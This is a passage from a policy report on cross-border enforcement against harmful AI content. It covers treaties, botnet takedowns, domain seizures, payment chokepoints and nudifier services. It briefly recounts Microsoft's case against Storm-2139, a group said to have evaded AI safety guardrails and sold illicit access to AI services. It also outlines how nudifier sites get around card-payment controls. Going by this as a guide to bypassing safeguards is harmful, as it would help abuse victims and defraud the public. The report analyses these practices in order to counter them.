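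Even a perfect order may produce only a false name and the address of a VPN server. The orders also don't cover financial services, so a prosecutor who wants to trace B's money through a foreign bank needs another legal procedure.

### The UN Convention

The UN Convention could eventually bring in countries that have stayed outside the Budapest Convention, including Russia and China. Its members must help one another collect electronic evidence of the crimes it defines and of any other crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Italy's offence exceeds that threshold, but France's is below it.

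The UN Convention against Cybercrime is not in force. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatories on 4 December but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs. The three are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*). The United States has not signed. Russia, China, Iran and Cambodia have, but signing doesn't oblige them to answer a request.

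Ratifying the treaty may not guarantee much help either. Qatar opted out of the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, which cover offences that criminals can now commit with AI. Vietnam declared that it would apply the treaty through its own laws, agreements with other states and the principle of reciprocity. Russia, which proposed the treaty, planned to submit it to parliament by the end of 2026 and to ratify it with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* (2026).

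States could in theory add labelling offences to the UN Cybercrime Convention, but rules on misleading content could help an authoritarian government pursue critics abroad. Meduza notes that Russia wanted the treaty to cover "extremism" and "discrediting the authorities", though the final text instead covers crimes such as hacking and fraud. A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider negotiating a protocol, which Propp sees as another opening for Russia to pursue its agenda of controlling information. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that governments have also failed to agree on how far outside groups may take part in the treaty's meetings.

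### Cooperation between civil regulators

Regulators can also help one another without involving the police or alleging a crime. In the United States, the main legal basis for this is the SAFE WEB Act of 2006, which Congress passed to improve enforcement against foreign spam, spyware and fraud. It lets the FTC share confidential files with foreign agencies and use its compulsory powers to gather evidence for them.

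The Act suits labelling better than the criminal treaties do, because it covers foreign agencies with civil or administrative powers and lets the FTC help even if the conduct would not break American law. The request must concern fraudulent or deceptive commercial practices, or practices similar to those the FTC itself polices. An unlabelled celebrity deepfake that promotes an investment could meet that test, and the FTC could then order an American web host to reveal who rented B's server. Most of C's political content would probably not count as commercial.

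The FTC decides whether to help, and it seems very unlikely to gather evidence for a European fine against an American AI company while Washington threatens tariffs over such fines. A request about B would not raise that conflict.

The FTC (2009) reported that it shared information in response to 38 requests in the Act's first three years, and that more than 17 enforcement actions by American and foreign authorities followed. By 2023 it had shared files 175 times with 43 agencies in 20 countries, and had issued more than 140 compulsory demands for evidence on behalf of 21 agencies from only eight countries (FTC, 2023). In one case, cooperation helped stop payments through Western Union and MoneyGram offices in Spain that were connected to a Nigerian email scam.

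That is about ten exchanges of files a year, and the FTC had brought at least 145 cross-border cases of its own since 2006. Over the same period American consumers reported 1.14 million cross-border frauds. Each case can stop a scheme with many victims, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but this kind of help seems to be available only for selected cases, not for every misleading advert. The Act expires on 30 September 2027 unless Congress renews it. *Cross-border fraud crackdown an ongoing priority, FTC tells Congress* (Miller, 2026) reported that the FTC again asked Congress in February 2026 to make the Act permanent.

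Spam enforcers have their own network, the Unsolicited Communications Enforcement Network (UCENET), which was called the London Action Plan until 2016. It grew out of a 2004 workshop in London organised by the FTC and Britain's Office of Fair Trading (de Natris, 2012, *Challenges for the London Action Plan*). Its members include agencies from 28 countries and companies such as Microsoft and Verizon, and they hold annual meetings and regular teleconferences (Digital Watch, *Unsolicited Communications Enforcement Network*).

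UCENet (2017) describes a memorandum under which members share intelligence and help with one another's investigations. SecurityBrief UK lists the eleven agencies that signed it in 2016, which came from Australia, Britain, Canada, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Africa, South Korea and the United States. It did not cover the countries where many of the producers described earlier seem to operate. Labelling authorities could cheaply set up a similar agreement, which would be useful against a careless advertising agency in Toronto or a fraud group that rents servers in Amsterdam.

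| Route | What the case must involve | Could a missing label be enough? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | A crime, often in both countries | Rarely | Available; ten months on average in 2013 |
| CLOUD Act agreements | A crime with a maximum of at least three years | Very unlikely | In use by Britain and Australia |
| EU e-Evidence orders | Any crime for subscriber data; usually a three-year maximum for content | Yes, for example under French criminal law | In force since August 2026, with gaps |
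| UN Convention | A crime it defines, or one with a four-year maximum | Only if the penalty is high | Three of 40 ratifications |
| SAFE WEB Act | Deceptive commercial practices | Possibly, for adverts | Expires in September 2027 unless renewed |

### Does cooperation deter anyone?

The best evidence comes from denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working. *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2017) covers attacks recorded in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. The attackers had put random false return addresses on their traffic. A victim's computer replies to those addresses, so anyone monitoring a block of unused addresses can see which machines are under attack, but not who is attacking them.

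Countries brought the Budapest Convention into force at different times, so researchers could compare attack numbers with and without it. They found that enforcing the Convention reduced attacks by at least 11.8 per cent, but found no similar effect in countries that had made a reservation on international cooperation. This suggests that a law against hacking is not enough without cooperation between countries.

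According to the university's summary (HKUST, 2017), the Convention helped the countries that joined but displaced crime to those that did not. Displacement can make a treaty look more effective than it is. Suppose two countries each suffer 100 attacks a month, and enforcement in one pushes six attacks to the other. The first now has 94 attacks and the second 106, so the first has about 11 per cent fewer, although the total is still 200.

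*Cyber Attacks* (Wang and Kim, 2009), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, used data from 62 countries between 2003 and 2007 to estimate that joining the Convention reduced attacks coming from a country by 16 to 25 per cent. This is weaker evidence about offenders, because they can attack through hijacked computers in other countries. In both studies, countries that joined may also have been improving their security in other ways.

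It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI content. Denial-of-service attacks are crimes under the Convention, so members had agreed to help one another against them, but no such agreement exists for missing labels. The comparison is closer for deepfake fraud. If European police became better at catching groups like B, some of these groups might give up, while others might buy adverts in countries with weaker police cooperation.

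### Who gets arrested

Police have arrested people accused of running schemes very similar to B's. In April 2025 Spanish police announced six arrests over an investment fraud that used deepfaked celebrities in its adverts and took about €19 million from 208 victims around the world. In October 2024 Hong Kong police arrested 27 people accused of using deepfakes in romance scams that took about US$46 million from victims in places including Taiwan, Singapore and India.

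Most of the victims in such cases may live abroad, but a police force that wanted to act could reach the suspects. Neither case depended on a labelling law. A group runs a much smaller risk in a place where the police take bribes or are unwilling to act.

State-backed operations like C are the hardest to prosecute. In February 2018 the United States charged 13 Russians and three companies over the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg organisation whose staff had posed as American activists on social media. The charges included conspiracy to defraud the United States and, for some defendants, bank fraud and identity theft. None of the 13 has stood trial, and Russia's constitution forbids it to extradite its citizens. One of the companies contested the case in court. Prosecutors dropped the charges against it in 2020, partly because a trial risked revealing sensitive information to a company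 that would probably never be punished.

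## How much did botnet takedowns and server seizures achieve?

Police who cannot arrest the people behind an operation may still be able to shut down its machines, as police forces and companies have done to botnets since at least 2008. Spam or attacks typically fell within days but recovered within weeks or months. Botnets are also vulnerable because their machines need outside instructions, whereas many producers of AI content can run a model on their own computers without them.

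### How a takedown works

The malicious software on a hijacked computer regularly contacts a *command-and-control server* for instructions on what to send and to whom. It usually finds that server through a domain name or internet address written into its code. If someone cuts the connection, the computer stays infected but receives no new instructions.

There are several ways to cut the link between infected computers and the server that controls them. Police can seize the server, or the companies that connect its hosting company to the internet can disconnect that company. A court can also order the registries and registrars that manage domain names to hand over the ones the botnet uses. The new holder then points those names at its own server, called a *sinkhole*, so that infected computers report to the defenders. This shows which computers are infected, and internet providers can then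 help the owners clean them.

Private companies often bring the court case. Microsoft sued the operators of two malware tools, Amadey and StealC, for deception, computer intrusion and violating its intellectual property. It obtained a temporary restraining order and asked for an injunction requiring registries and registrars to transfer the domains to it. Such an order works even if the defendants never appear, because the registries have to carry it out. In a 2025 action against the malware Lumma, Microsoft and its partners seized about 2,300 domains and redirected more than 1,300 of them to sinkholes.

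### McColo and Rustock

McColo was a Californian hosting company whose customers included the controllers of several large botnets. Complaints about it had achieved nothing, but a Washington Post investigation led its two internet suppliers to disconnect it on 11 November 2008. According to *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009), six major botnets lost their controllers at once, and some reports put spam at a third of its previous volume. Clayton found a clear drop at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. On some days before the disconnection, it had rejected 900,000 emails sent to addresses that didn't exist, and afterwards it rejected about 50,000 a day.

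Spam was back at its old volume by the second half of March 2009, about four months after the takedown, according to Google data in Hines (2009), *Google: Spam Keeps on Trucking*. American Banker's *Spam Takes a Holiday With Host Takedown* had warned that the effect would be short, because the code of one botnet, Srizbi, included instructions for finding other servers. When Real Host, a Latvian company, was disconnected in August 2009, spam fell by 38 per cent but returned to normal within a few days, according to Virus Bulletin's *Take-down of rogue ISP sees temporary drop in spam levels* (2009).

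The operation against Rustock, a botnet that sent a large share of the world's spam, was more thorough. Microsoft obtained a federal court order, and on 16 March 2011 its team and law enforcement agents took equipment from hosting sites in seven American cities, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels take a nose dive as Rustock apparently taken down* (2011). Infected computers that lost their server would try a set of fallback "resurrection domains". Krebs on Security (2011) reported that Microsoft had registered some of these domains and was asking registrars to block others, because buying them all would become very expensive.

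ITPro's *The impact of the Rustock takedown* reports that Symantec measured 40 per cent less spam the day after the Rustock seizure than a week earlier. Microsoft then worked with internet providers to clean infected computers. By its own count, the number of infected addresses fell 56 per cent, from about 1.6 million in late March to 703,000 in mid-June (Microsoft, 2011). The fall was 69 per cent in India but only 35 per cent in the United States, where the seizures took place. Some of the decline may be due to people replacing old computers.

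Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data*, compared twelve takedowns using 127 billion spam messages sent to bait addresses over a decade. They estimated how many of each internet provider's customers were sending spam, built a statistical model to predict that number from week to week, and tested whether it departed from the prediction after each takedown. Six takedowns produced a significant fall in the first week, but only three showed a fall over six weeks.

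Rustock was one of the three, with a fall of 20 per cent in the first week and 14 per cent over six weeks. For McColo, a first-week fall of 17 per cent turned into a rise of 45 per cent. The model counts any unexplained change in those weeks as an effect of the takedown, so the rise doesn't prove that the takedown made things worse. Spammers may also have infected new computers to replace those they had lost. The data came from a single set of bait addresses, so some gangs may be missing from it.

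Edwards and colleagues concluded that takedowns probably did not drive the long decline in spam after 2010. They suggested that the causes were better filters and pressure on the banks that processed spammers' payments, which the next section covers.

### Emotet and Operation Endgame

Emotet spread by email and installed other criminals' malware on the computers it infected. In January 2021 an international police operation seized its servers. The police then used those servers to send infected computers an instruction to uninstall the malware, which took effect on 25 April (The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*). Few takedowns have been as complete, but Emotet began sending emails again on 15 November. Until then, Duncan (2021), in *Emotet Returns*, had seen nothing new from it apart from some leftover emails in the first weeks. According to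 Check Point's *Malware Spotlight*, its activity after the return was at least half the January level and still rising.

The operation had removed the servers and the infections, but evidently some people who could rebuild them remained. Ten months without new infections from one of the world's most active botnets was still worthwhile, and much longer than the pause after McColo.

Operation Endgame, a police campaign that began in May 2024, targets malware that gives other criminals, such as ransomware gangs, their first access to a computer. In its first phase, police arrested four people, took down more than 100 servers and seized over 2,000 domains (Fortune, 2024). The arrests took place in Ukraine and Armenia, so some of the suspects were in countries willing to help.

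Police had to act again in May 2025, a year after the first phase of Operation Endgame. They were partly targeting successor groups that had emerged since then, according to Securing Industry's *Operation ENDGAME cracks down on ransomware*. Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025) lists more than 300 servers and warrants for 20 people. In November 2025 police disrupted or took down more than 1,000 servers, but TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs* reported that DanaBot, a target in May, had resurfaced.

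Police may have to repeat a takedown within months, as they did with StealC, a program that steals passwords. It was among the targets in June 2026, when authorities neutralised 326 servers and 142 domains (Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues*, 2026). The Dutch police described this on their *Operation Endgame* page as taking StealC offline "once again". Less than five months later, investigators dismantled another 102 servers tied to it. This was part of the latest phase, announced on 12 November 2026, in which police in nine countries seized 235 servers and 257 domains (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*).

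Counts of servers and domains measure how much the police removed, but not how much crime fell as a result. According to its own website, Operation Endgame has shifted from targeting single threats to targeting whole chains of linked tools, such as Amadey, which breaks into a computer, and StealC, which then steals the passwords.

### Websites that sell attacks

The most careful measurements concern websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. In December 2018 the FBI took down 15 of them. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined five months of traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers, and found only a temporary reduction in attacks. One of the sites soon returned under a new domain.

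Police in several countries tried again on a larger scale. On 14 December 2022 they seized 49 domains belonging to 48 services, about half of those operating, and on 5 May 2023 they seized 13 more. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect using four datasets: two networks of decoy machines, alerts from a security company, and the services' own published counts. It analysed each dataset as an interrupted time series, as Kigerl did for spam, and allowed for the time of year.

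The first wave of seizures cut attacks by 20 to 40 per cent, for at most about six weeks. This may overstate the effect, because attacks often decline around Christmas. Two of the four datasets showed a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when there had been no seizures. The second wave had no significant effect in any of the four datasets. Some of the researchers had helped the police monitor and rank the services, so they had no obvious motive to play down the results.

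A 30 per cent drop that lasts six weeks removes about 3.5 per cent of a year's attacks. To keep attacks 30 per cent lower all year, police would have to repeat the operation about every six weeks and get the same result each time.

Twenty-five of the 48 services seized in the first wave returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 seized in the second wave returned, half of them within 42 hours. Their new domains attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors than the old ones, so the seizures hurt individual businesses. But the total number of attacks recovered, so customers evidently went elsewhere. The two largest services, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that services reported, survived both waves.

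American registrars held 88 per cent of the domains seized in December 2022 but only 69 per cent of those seized in May 2023, which suggests that some operators responded to the first wave by moving to registrars less exposed to American courts. The numbers are small, with only 13 domains in the second wave.

British police had more success deterring customers. From December 2017 to June 2018, they spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts warning people who searched for attack-for-hire services that using them was illegal. Attacks on British targets stayed flat while attacks on other countries rose, but the effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped.

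### Why some results lasted longer

| Target | What the defenders did | First effect | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, 2008 | Internet suppliers disconnected the host | Spam down by as much as two-thirds | Old volume after four months |
| Rustock, 2011 | Seized servers, bought fallback domains, cleaned computers | Spam down 40 per cent | Infected addresses down 56 per cent after three months |
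| Emotet, 2021 | Seized servers, removed the malware | Almost no activity | Back after ten months at half its old level or more |
| Attack services, December 2022 | Seized 49 domains | Attacks down 20–40 per cent | Recovered within about six weeks |
| Attack services, May 2023 | Seized 13 domains | No significant change | All 11 services returned |

Rustock and Emotet stayed down longest, and in both cases the defenders dealt with the infected computers as well as the servers. Against Rustock, they also blocked the route the computers could have used to find a new controller. McColo's suppliers did neither, so the botnets' operators only had to reconnect to computers they had already infected.

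Physical seizure may also matter. Edwards and colleagues note that police seized equipment in the two takedowns with the largest falls over six weeks, Rustock and another botnet called Bredolab. Four takedowns that only disrupted communications, including McColo, began with a fall and ended with a rise. But two successes are too few to separate the effect of seizing equipment from that of planning a more thorough operation.

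The evidence on arrests is mixed. The Bredolab operation included an arrest and had the largest six-week fall of the twelve operations studied, at 17 per cent. Another consisted only of arrests, and spam-sending rose afterwards. Arrests can also target the wrong level of an organisation, or leave enough people free to start again. With the attack services, a further obstacle was that customers still wanted to buy.

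### The case against Storm-2139

Microsoft has used the same kind of lawsuit against people who misused AI. In December 2024 it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, and the court unsealed the case in January 2025 (Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails*, 2025). Microsoft accused members of the group, which it called Storm-2139, of selling illicit access to AI services, including its own Azure OpenAI Service, which customers used to make content such as non-consensual sexual images of celebrities.

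In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants by alias in its post *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025). It placed "Fiz" in Iran, "Drago" in Britain, "cg-dot" in Hong Kong and "Asakuri" in Vietnam, though a diagram in the post puts Asakuri in China. It described cg-dot as a creator of the group's tools and the other three as providers, who adapted the tools and supplied them to users. Microsoft had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to avoid disrupting possible criminal investigations.

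The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the business. Members of the group began speculating about who the unnamed defendants were, and some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Others emailed the lawyers to blame fellow members. Microsoft said it was preparing criminal referrals to authorities in the United States and abroad.

Microsoft called the seizure an effective disruption and a strong deterrent. The angry messages suggest that it alarmed the group, but they don't show how many customers found another supplier. Evidence from the attack services suggests that many would have looked for one.

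The case does show that a company like producer A can do more than mark its own output. The company in this case could see the misuse, had its own grounds to sue, and did not have to wait for a foreign police force. It also got control of the website before it knew who the defendants were. A court in Virginia would find it much harder to make someone in Iran pay damages.

### The Doppelganger domains

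In September 2024 the US Justice Department also seized 32 domains used by Doppelganger, a state-backed Russian campaign like producer C. Doppelganger is known for copying the websites of real news organisations, including the Washington Post and Fox News. The department linked it to Russian companies directed by the presidential administration. It based the seizure on trademark and money-laundering law, so it did not need a rule about AI.

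Doppelganger continued after the seizure, which removed web addresses but left the people, their funding and their ability to open new social media accounts in place. CeMAS, a German research centre, was still finding the operation's posts on X in the weeks before Germany's election in February 2025.

Losing a domain also harms C less than it harmed the attack services. Their customers had to find the new address themselves, and most did not. Doppelganger's readers mostly arrived through links on social media, so the operators could register another domain and post a new link. B's victims likewise arrive by clicking on an advert, so if police seize its website, B has to change the link in the advert.

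Seizure should do more damage to a business with returning customers, such as Storm-2139. Warning adverts might help there too, since its customers knew they were paying for something illicit, whereas B's victims don't know they are dealing with a fraud.

### A downloaded model has no control server

Botnet takedowns are possible because the operator has to stay in contact with thousands of computers that belong to other people. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it on one machine and generate images or text without an internet connection, so there is no signal to redirect to a sinkhole and no instruction that police could send to uninstall the model.

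The botnets most like a downloaded model are peer-to-peer ones, in which infected computers pass instructions to one another without a central server. One of these, Sality, was active from 2003 until the security company CrowdStrike and law enforcement disrupted it in 2026, according to TechRadar's *A botnet running for 23 years with over 15,000 endpoints*. They used the communication between Sality's computers to redirect thousands of them, but a downloaded model doesn't have to communicate with anything.

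Police can still seize the infrastructure around the model, including websites that sell access to someone else's AI service, domains that carry the finished content and, in some cases, the rented server on which the model runs. A US court could, for example, order the American company that hosts CopyCop's sites to disconnect them. It could also order a website to stop offering a particular model for download, but this would slow only new users.

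All of these steps need a legal ground. The botnet cases relied on laws against breaking into computers, and the Doppelganger case on trademark and money laundering laws. B's fraud would be enough, but in most countries a missing label alone probably would not.

An operator who has a copy of the model can easily replace a seized server. The smaller Llama model mentioned earlier has 8 billion parameters, so at two bytes per parameter it takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. If Dutch police seized a server that B had rented in Amsterdam, B could load the same model onto a machine in another country and be working again that day. The police would gain more from the server's records, which might reveal who paid for it and which advertising accounts B was using.

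## Can cutting off payments, hosting and app stores stop producers abroad?

An illicit business that loses a rented server can rent another the same day, but a bank is much harder to replace. A Russian seller of counterfeit drugs who wants Americans to pay by card needs a bank that will accept the payments, and few banks want such a customer. When card networks acted on complaints about these sellers in 2011 and 2012, most of those targeted had to change banks, and some closed. Similar pressure now affects services that sell fake nude images of real people, though they have more ways to take money without a bank. Cutting off payments does little to B and C, which sell nothing to the public.

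### Counting the suppliers at each step

*Value-chain analysis* is a method for finding a business's chokepoints. The analyst lists everything the business needs to turn an advert into money, counts the suppliers at each step and looks for steps with few suppliers where switching between them is slow.

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues applied the method to spam. One example is an email for Viagra that a botnet sent in October 2010. The link led to a domain from a Russian registrar, a shop hosted in Brazil and a payment page in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan took the money, and the tablets arrived ten days later from Chennai, India. No single government could have acted against the whole chain.

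The researchers collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam and followed those that advertised drugs, replica luxury goods or pirated software. The links led to 69,002 domains, but only 45 businesses were behind them. These businesses, called affiliate programmes, ran the shops and paid spammers a commission, typically 30 to 50 per cent of each sale.

To find out who handled the money, the researchers tried to buy goods 120 times with prepaid Visa cards. Seventy-six payments were authorised and 56 were completed. The card issuer gave them its records, which identified the seller's bank.

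| What the seller needed | Available suppliers | Concentration in the spam data | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name | About 900 accredited registrars | One Russian registrar had almost 40% of domains | Often under $1 each in bulk |
| Web hosting | Thousands of companies and millions of hijacked computers | One Romanian company hosted just over 10% of web servers | On demand, at low cost |
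| Card payments | Few banks willing to take such sellers | Three banks handled over 95% of the advertised goods | Days or weeks, with set-up fees |

The 95 per cent figure is an estimate weighted by the volume of spam. The researchers could not buy from every site, so they assumed that all shops in a programme used the same bank. Their purchases confirmed this, with two small exceptions. The figure excludes pornography and gambling.

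The researchers kept buying for another four months, during which many programmes changed banks but only one new bank appeared. This suggests that few other banks would have taken the sellers, though sellers may also have relied on so few because nobody was yet putting much pressure on them.

Levchenko and colleagues doubted that complaints to the sellers' banks would work quickly enough, and the goods were not necessarily illegal in those banks' countries. They proposed that American banks refuse certain kinds of card payment to the few banks that served spammers. Investigators could use test purchases to update the list of these banks faster than sellers could open new accounts. American banks had already done something similar with online gambling.

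### What happened when brand owners complained

Card networks chose a different method, and several of the same researchers measured its effects in *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012). The paper explains that a seller's bank is open to pressure because it bears the loss if customers dispute their payments and the seller has disappeared. Banks therefore charge risky sellers more and commonly hold back 10 per cent of their revenue for three to six months. A seller that loses its account may also lose this reserve, which can exceed a million dollars.

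Under agreements reached around 2010, a brand owner could buy a counterfeit from a website and send the evidence to the card network. The network identified the seller's bank and told it to act or face fines. In June 2011 Visa also classified online pharmacies as high-risk and raised its fines.

Over two years, McCoy and colleagues placed 676 orders with 40 affiliate programmes, and 429 of the orders succeeded. They also obtained data on about 170 complaints. Sellers usually stopped using an account within 30 days of a complaint about it.

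The researchers compared 48 discontinued accounts that had drawn complaints with 185 that had not. After a complaint, 69 per cent of the sellers' next payments went through a different bank, compared with 45 per cent without one. The researchers could not buy from the seller again in 21 per cent of cases with a complaint and 18 per cent of cases without.

Complaints therefore forced many sellers to move, but the overall difference in closures between accounts with and without complaints was small. It came entirely from counterfeit software, where purchases stopped after 6 of 16 accounts with complaints and 8 of 44 without. Among drug sellers, purchases stopped after 4 of 32 accounts with complaints and 26 of 141 without, so complaints made no visible difference. These numbers are small, and a failed order could also mean that the seller had recognised a test buyer.

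Posts on the sellers' private forums support the result for software, however. One participant wrote that "the sun is setting" on the trade, and a week later that all the programmes had closed. A major software company had pursued every programme and then every new account the programmes opened. The campaign against drug sellers still hurt them, although it was less thorough and their business was larger and more profitable. One of their advertisers complained in March 2012 that "Visa is burning us with napalm".

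Sellers responded by trying to keep investigators out. Fourteen drug programmes phoned customers to confirm orders, and others asked for a scan of a driving licence or a prescription. Some blocked cards from banks that investigators had used, or served only existing customers. These checks also drove away genuine buyers. An advertiser for one programme that demanded photo identification said only about 10 per cent of orders were being completed.

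Two software sellers removed the complaining company's products but went on selling counterfeits of other brands. The company then had no grounds to complain, and the sellers' banks kept them as customers.

Other sellers disguised what they sold. Each card payment carries a code for the type of business. In 2010 almost 90 per cent of the drug purchases had the right code, but by mid-2012 almost 70 per cent had a wrong one, such as the code for a grocery shop. One software seller put its payments through a Spanish car rental company. Such arrangements broke the card networks' rules, and a bank could close the account as soon as it noticed.

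Some sellers turned to PayPal, Western Union or Bitcoin, but by all accounts the software sellers who did so failed. In an earlier study of a large online pharmacy, more than 95 per cent of revenue came through card networks. AI services may depend less on cards, because cryptocurrency is now much easier to use.

### Services that make fake nude images

The closest AI equivalent of these shops is the *nudifier*, a website, app or chatbot that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude image. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) reports that these images often already carry a watermark or the words "AI-generated". A label does little for the person shown, so the question for enforcement is whether anyone can stop the service itself.

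*Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) examined 20 popular nudification sites as they stood in July 2024, 19 of which specialised in undressing women. An image cost 31 cents on average at the cheapest paid level, and seven sites charged their top customers for removing the watermark. The researchers studied only what the sites advertised, because testing them would have meant uploading photographs of real people.

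Seventeen of the 20 sites accepted cryptocurrency, and five accepted nothing else. Four gave a discount of 10 to 20 per cent for paying with it. Eight took PayPal and seven took cards. Twelve let customers sign in with a Google account. Eight paid affiliates for bringing in customers, usually 25 to 50 per cent of the revenue, much as the drug programmes had paid spammers.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, studied a larger group of 85 sites in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*. It found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and that 53 offered Google sign-in. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites Indicator's estimate that the business is worth more than 36 million dollars. Estimates like this depend on guesses about how many visitors pay.

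The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found 181 nudify sites in March 2026, with more than 40 million unique visitors a month between them. Of these, 104 used Cloudflare and 65 had registered their domain with Namecheap. Many belonged to the same operators, who seemed to keep several sites partly so that losing one would not matter much. The institute found no sign that the mainstream suppliers knew what they were supporting.

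As with spam, then, a few companies serve much of the market for hosting nudifiers, but a customer they reject can soon move to another host. Cloudflare could disrupt more than half of these sites at once, but only until they moved. The institute therefore recommends that suppliers act together.

Cutting off payments is less effective than it was in 2011. Many sites displayed the logos of familiar payment companies, but the institute did not check whether all of them accepted those payments. When it looked closely at 28 busy sites, it found card payments that passed through cryptocurrency intermediaries. The customer sees an ordinary Visa page, but the seller receives cryptocurrency and may not need a bank account for card sales.

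Other routes also avoid the seller's bank. At least four of the 28 sites accepted Telegram Stars, a currency that users of the messaging app can buy through Apple's or Google's app store. One site recruited people to accept customers' money through their own Venmo or Cash App accounts, and advertised earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

These methods still have weak points. The intermediary that turns card payments into cryptocurrency needs a bank, and Apple and Google could press Telegram over what people can buy with Stars. Each extra step probably puts off some customers, as the identity checks did with the drug programmes' customers, though nobody seems to have measured how many.

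### What happened when suppliers withdrew

The clearest success was the closure in May 2025 of MrDeepFakes, a site for fake sexual videos with more than 650,000 users and a forum where people learned to make them. According to its closing notice, a "critical service provider" had withdrawn permanently and the site had lost data. Ding and colleagues could not identify the provider. The loss of data may explain why the site did not move to another host, as the spammers did after McColo.

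Civitai, an American site for sharing image models and add-ons for them, lost its card processing in May 2025 because it allowed explicit AI-generated images. It stayed online and turned to other payment methods. That spring, under pressure from payment companies, it also banned models made to imitate real people. But users had already downloaded copies, and they re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, another model-sharing site, according to a finding by the news site 404 Media cited by Ding and colleagues.

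App stores can act faster, because they control what their customers see. In early 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group, reported finding 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress people in photographs. It counted 705 million downloads of these apps and $117 million in spending on them, though some of those downloads and some of that spending may have been for other uses.

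Both companies then removed dozens of apps. In March 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could still find nudifiers in both stores with common search terms, but by June the same searches no longer showed them. App stores cannot remove websites, which people can open in any browser.

In June 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued Joy Timeline HK Limited, the company behind a nudifier called CrushAI, to stop it advertising on Meta's platforms. Meta said the company had repeatedly got round its checks after Meta removed earlier adverts. Meta sued in Hong Kong, where the company was based, so it did not need to have an American judgment enforced abroad. A European regulator could not have used this route for a fine, because Meta was enforcing its own terms of service.

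The suit concerned only one of many advertisers. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) counted at least 9,156 adverts for 11 nudifying tools on Facebook and Instagram after 10 September 2025. Ten leading sites received more than 10 million visits that October, 4 per cent more than six months earlier. The pressure of 2025 did not shrink this part of the market, although the market might have grown faster without it.

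Nobody has pursued nudifiers as persistently as the software company pursued its counterfeiters. The company was protecting its own sales and could pay for test purchases month after month. The women in nudified images have no comparable budget, and payment firms have little to gain from looking for sellers they would have to reject. In 2025, 47 American attorneys general asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others to find and remove these sellers themselves instead of waiting for complaints.

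### The EU's ban

Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The fine can reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, more than double the maximum for a missing label. The ban fills a gap in Article 50, the Act's labelling rule, because a nudifier could comply with that rule by marking its images.

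A regulator will face the same obstacles collecting this fine abroad as it would with any other. One of the busiest nudifiers in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study was registered in both England and Belize, and its terms of service were governed by Estonian law. The company used separate entities to collect customers' money and to provide the service. None of the 14 companies the institute could identify was registered only in a country with transparent ownership records.

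The ban may have more effect through the suppliers. Visa's 2011 rules already barred banks from processing certain illegal sales, and a European bank or payment company now has a clear legal reason to refuse a nudifier. National authorities also have a much better case for removing a prohibited system from the market than for removing one that lacks a watermark. The ban is days old, so there is no evidence yet of its effect.

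### Which producers this reaches

Cutting off payments works best against businesses that sell openly to many strangers, because investigators can find and pay them just as customers do. Most nudifiers sell this way, as do people who take commissions on ordinary marketplaces. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 offers of AI-made sexual content on Fiverr, a site for hiring freelancers, and found that 88 per cent broke Fiverr's rules. Fiverr can remove those sellers without help from any government.

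Payment firms cannot stop people who make fake sexual images for free. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, found 24,105 fake sexual images and videos on the anonymous forum 4chan. A small group made most of them and taught others how to do it. One person made 780. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found forum users who made images on request to win other users' admiration, though some also posted payment links.

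Producer A depends on card payments more than any of these, but regulators already have easier ways to reach it. Its app can also be used to put pressure on it. Ding and colleagues cite a report from April 2026 that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualised deepfakes.

B doesn't deliver a product to its victims, so it has no shop to protect. It can ask them to pay by bank transfer or cryptocurrency, which are much harder to reverse than card payments. An investigator could answer B's advert, pretend to invest and report the receiving account to the bank, much as a brand owner makes a test purchase. But fraud groups often use accounts in other people's names, which are easier to replace than an account approved for card payments. B's own payments for adverts may be a better target, and the next section covers checks on advertisers.

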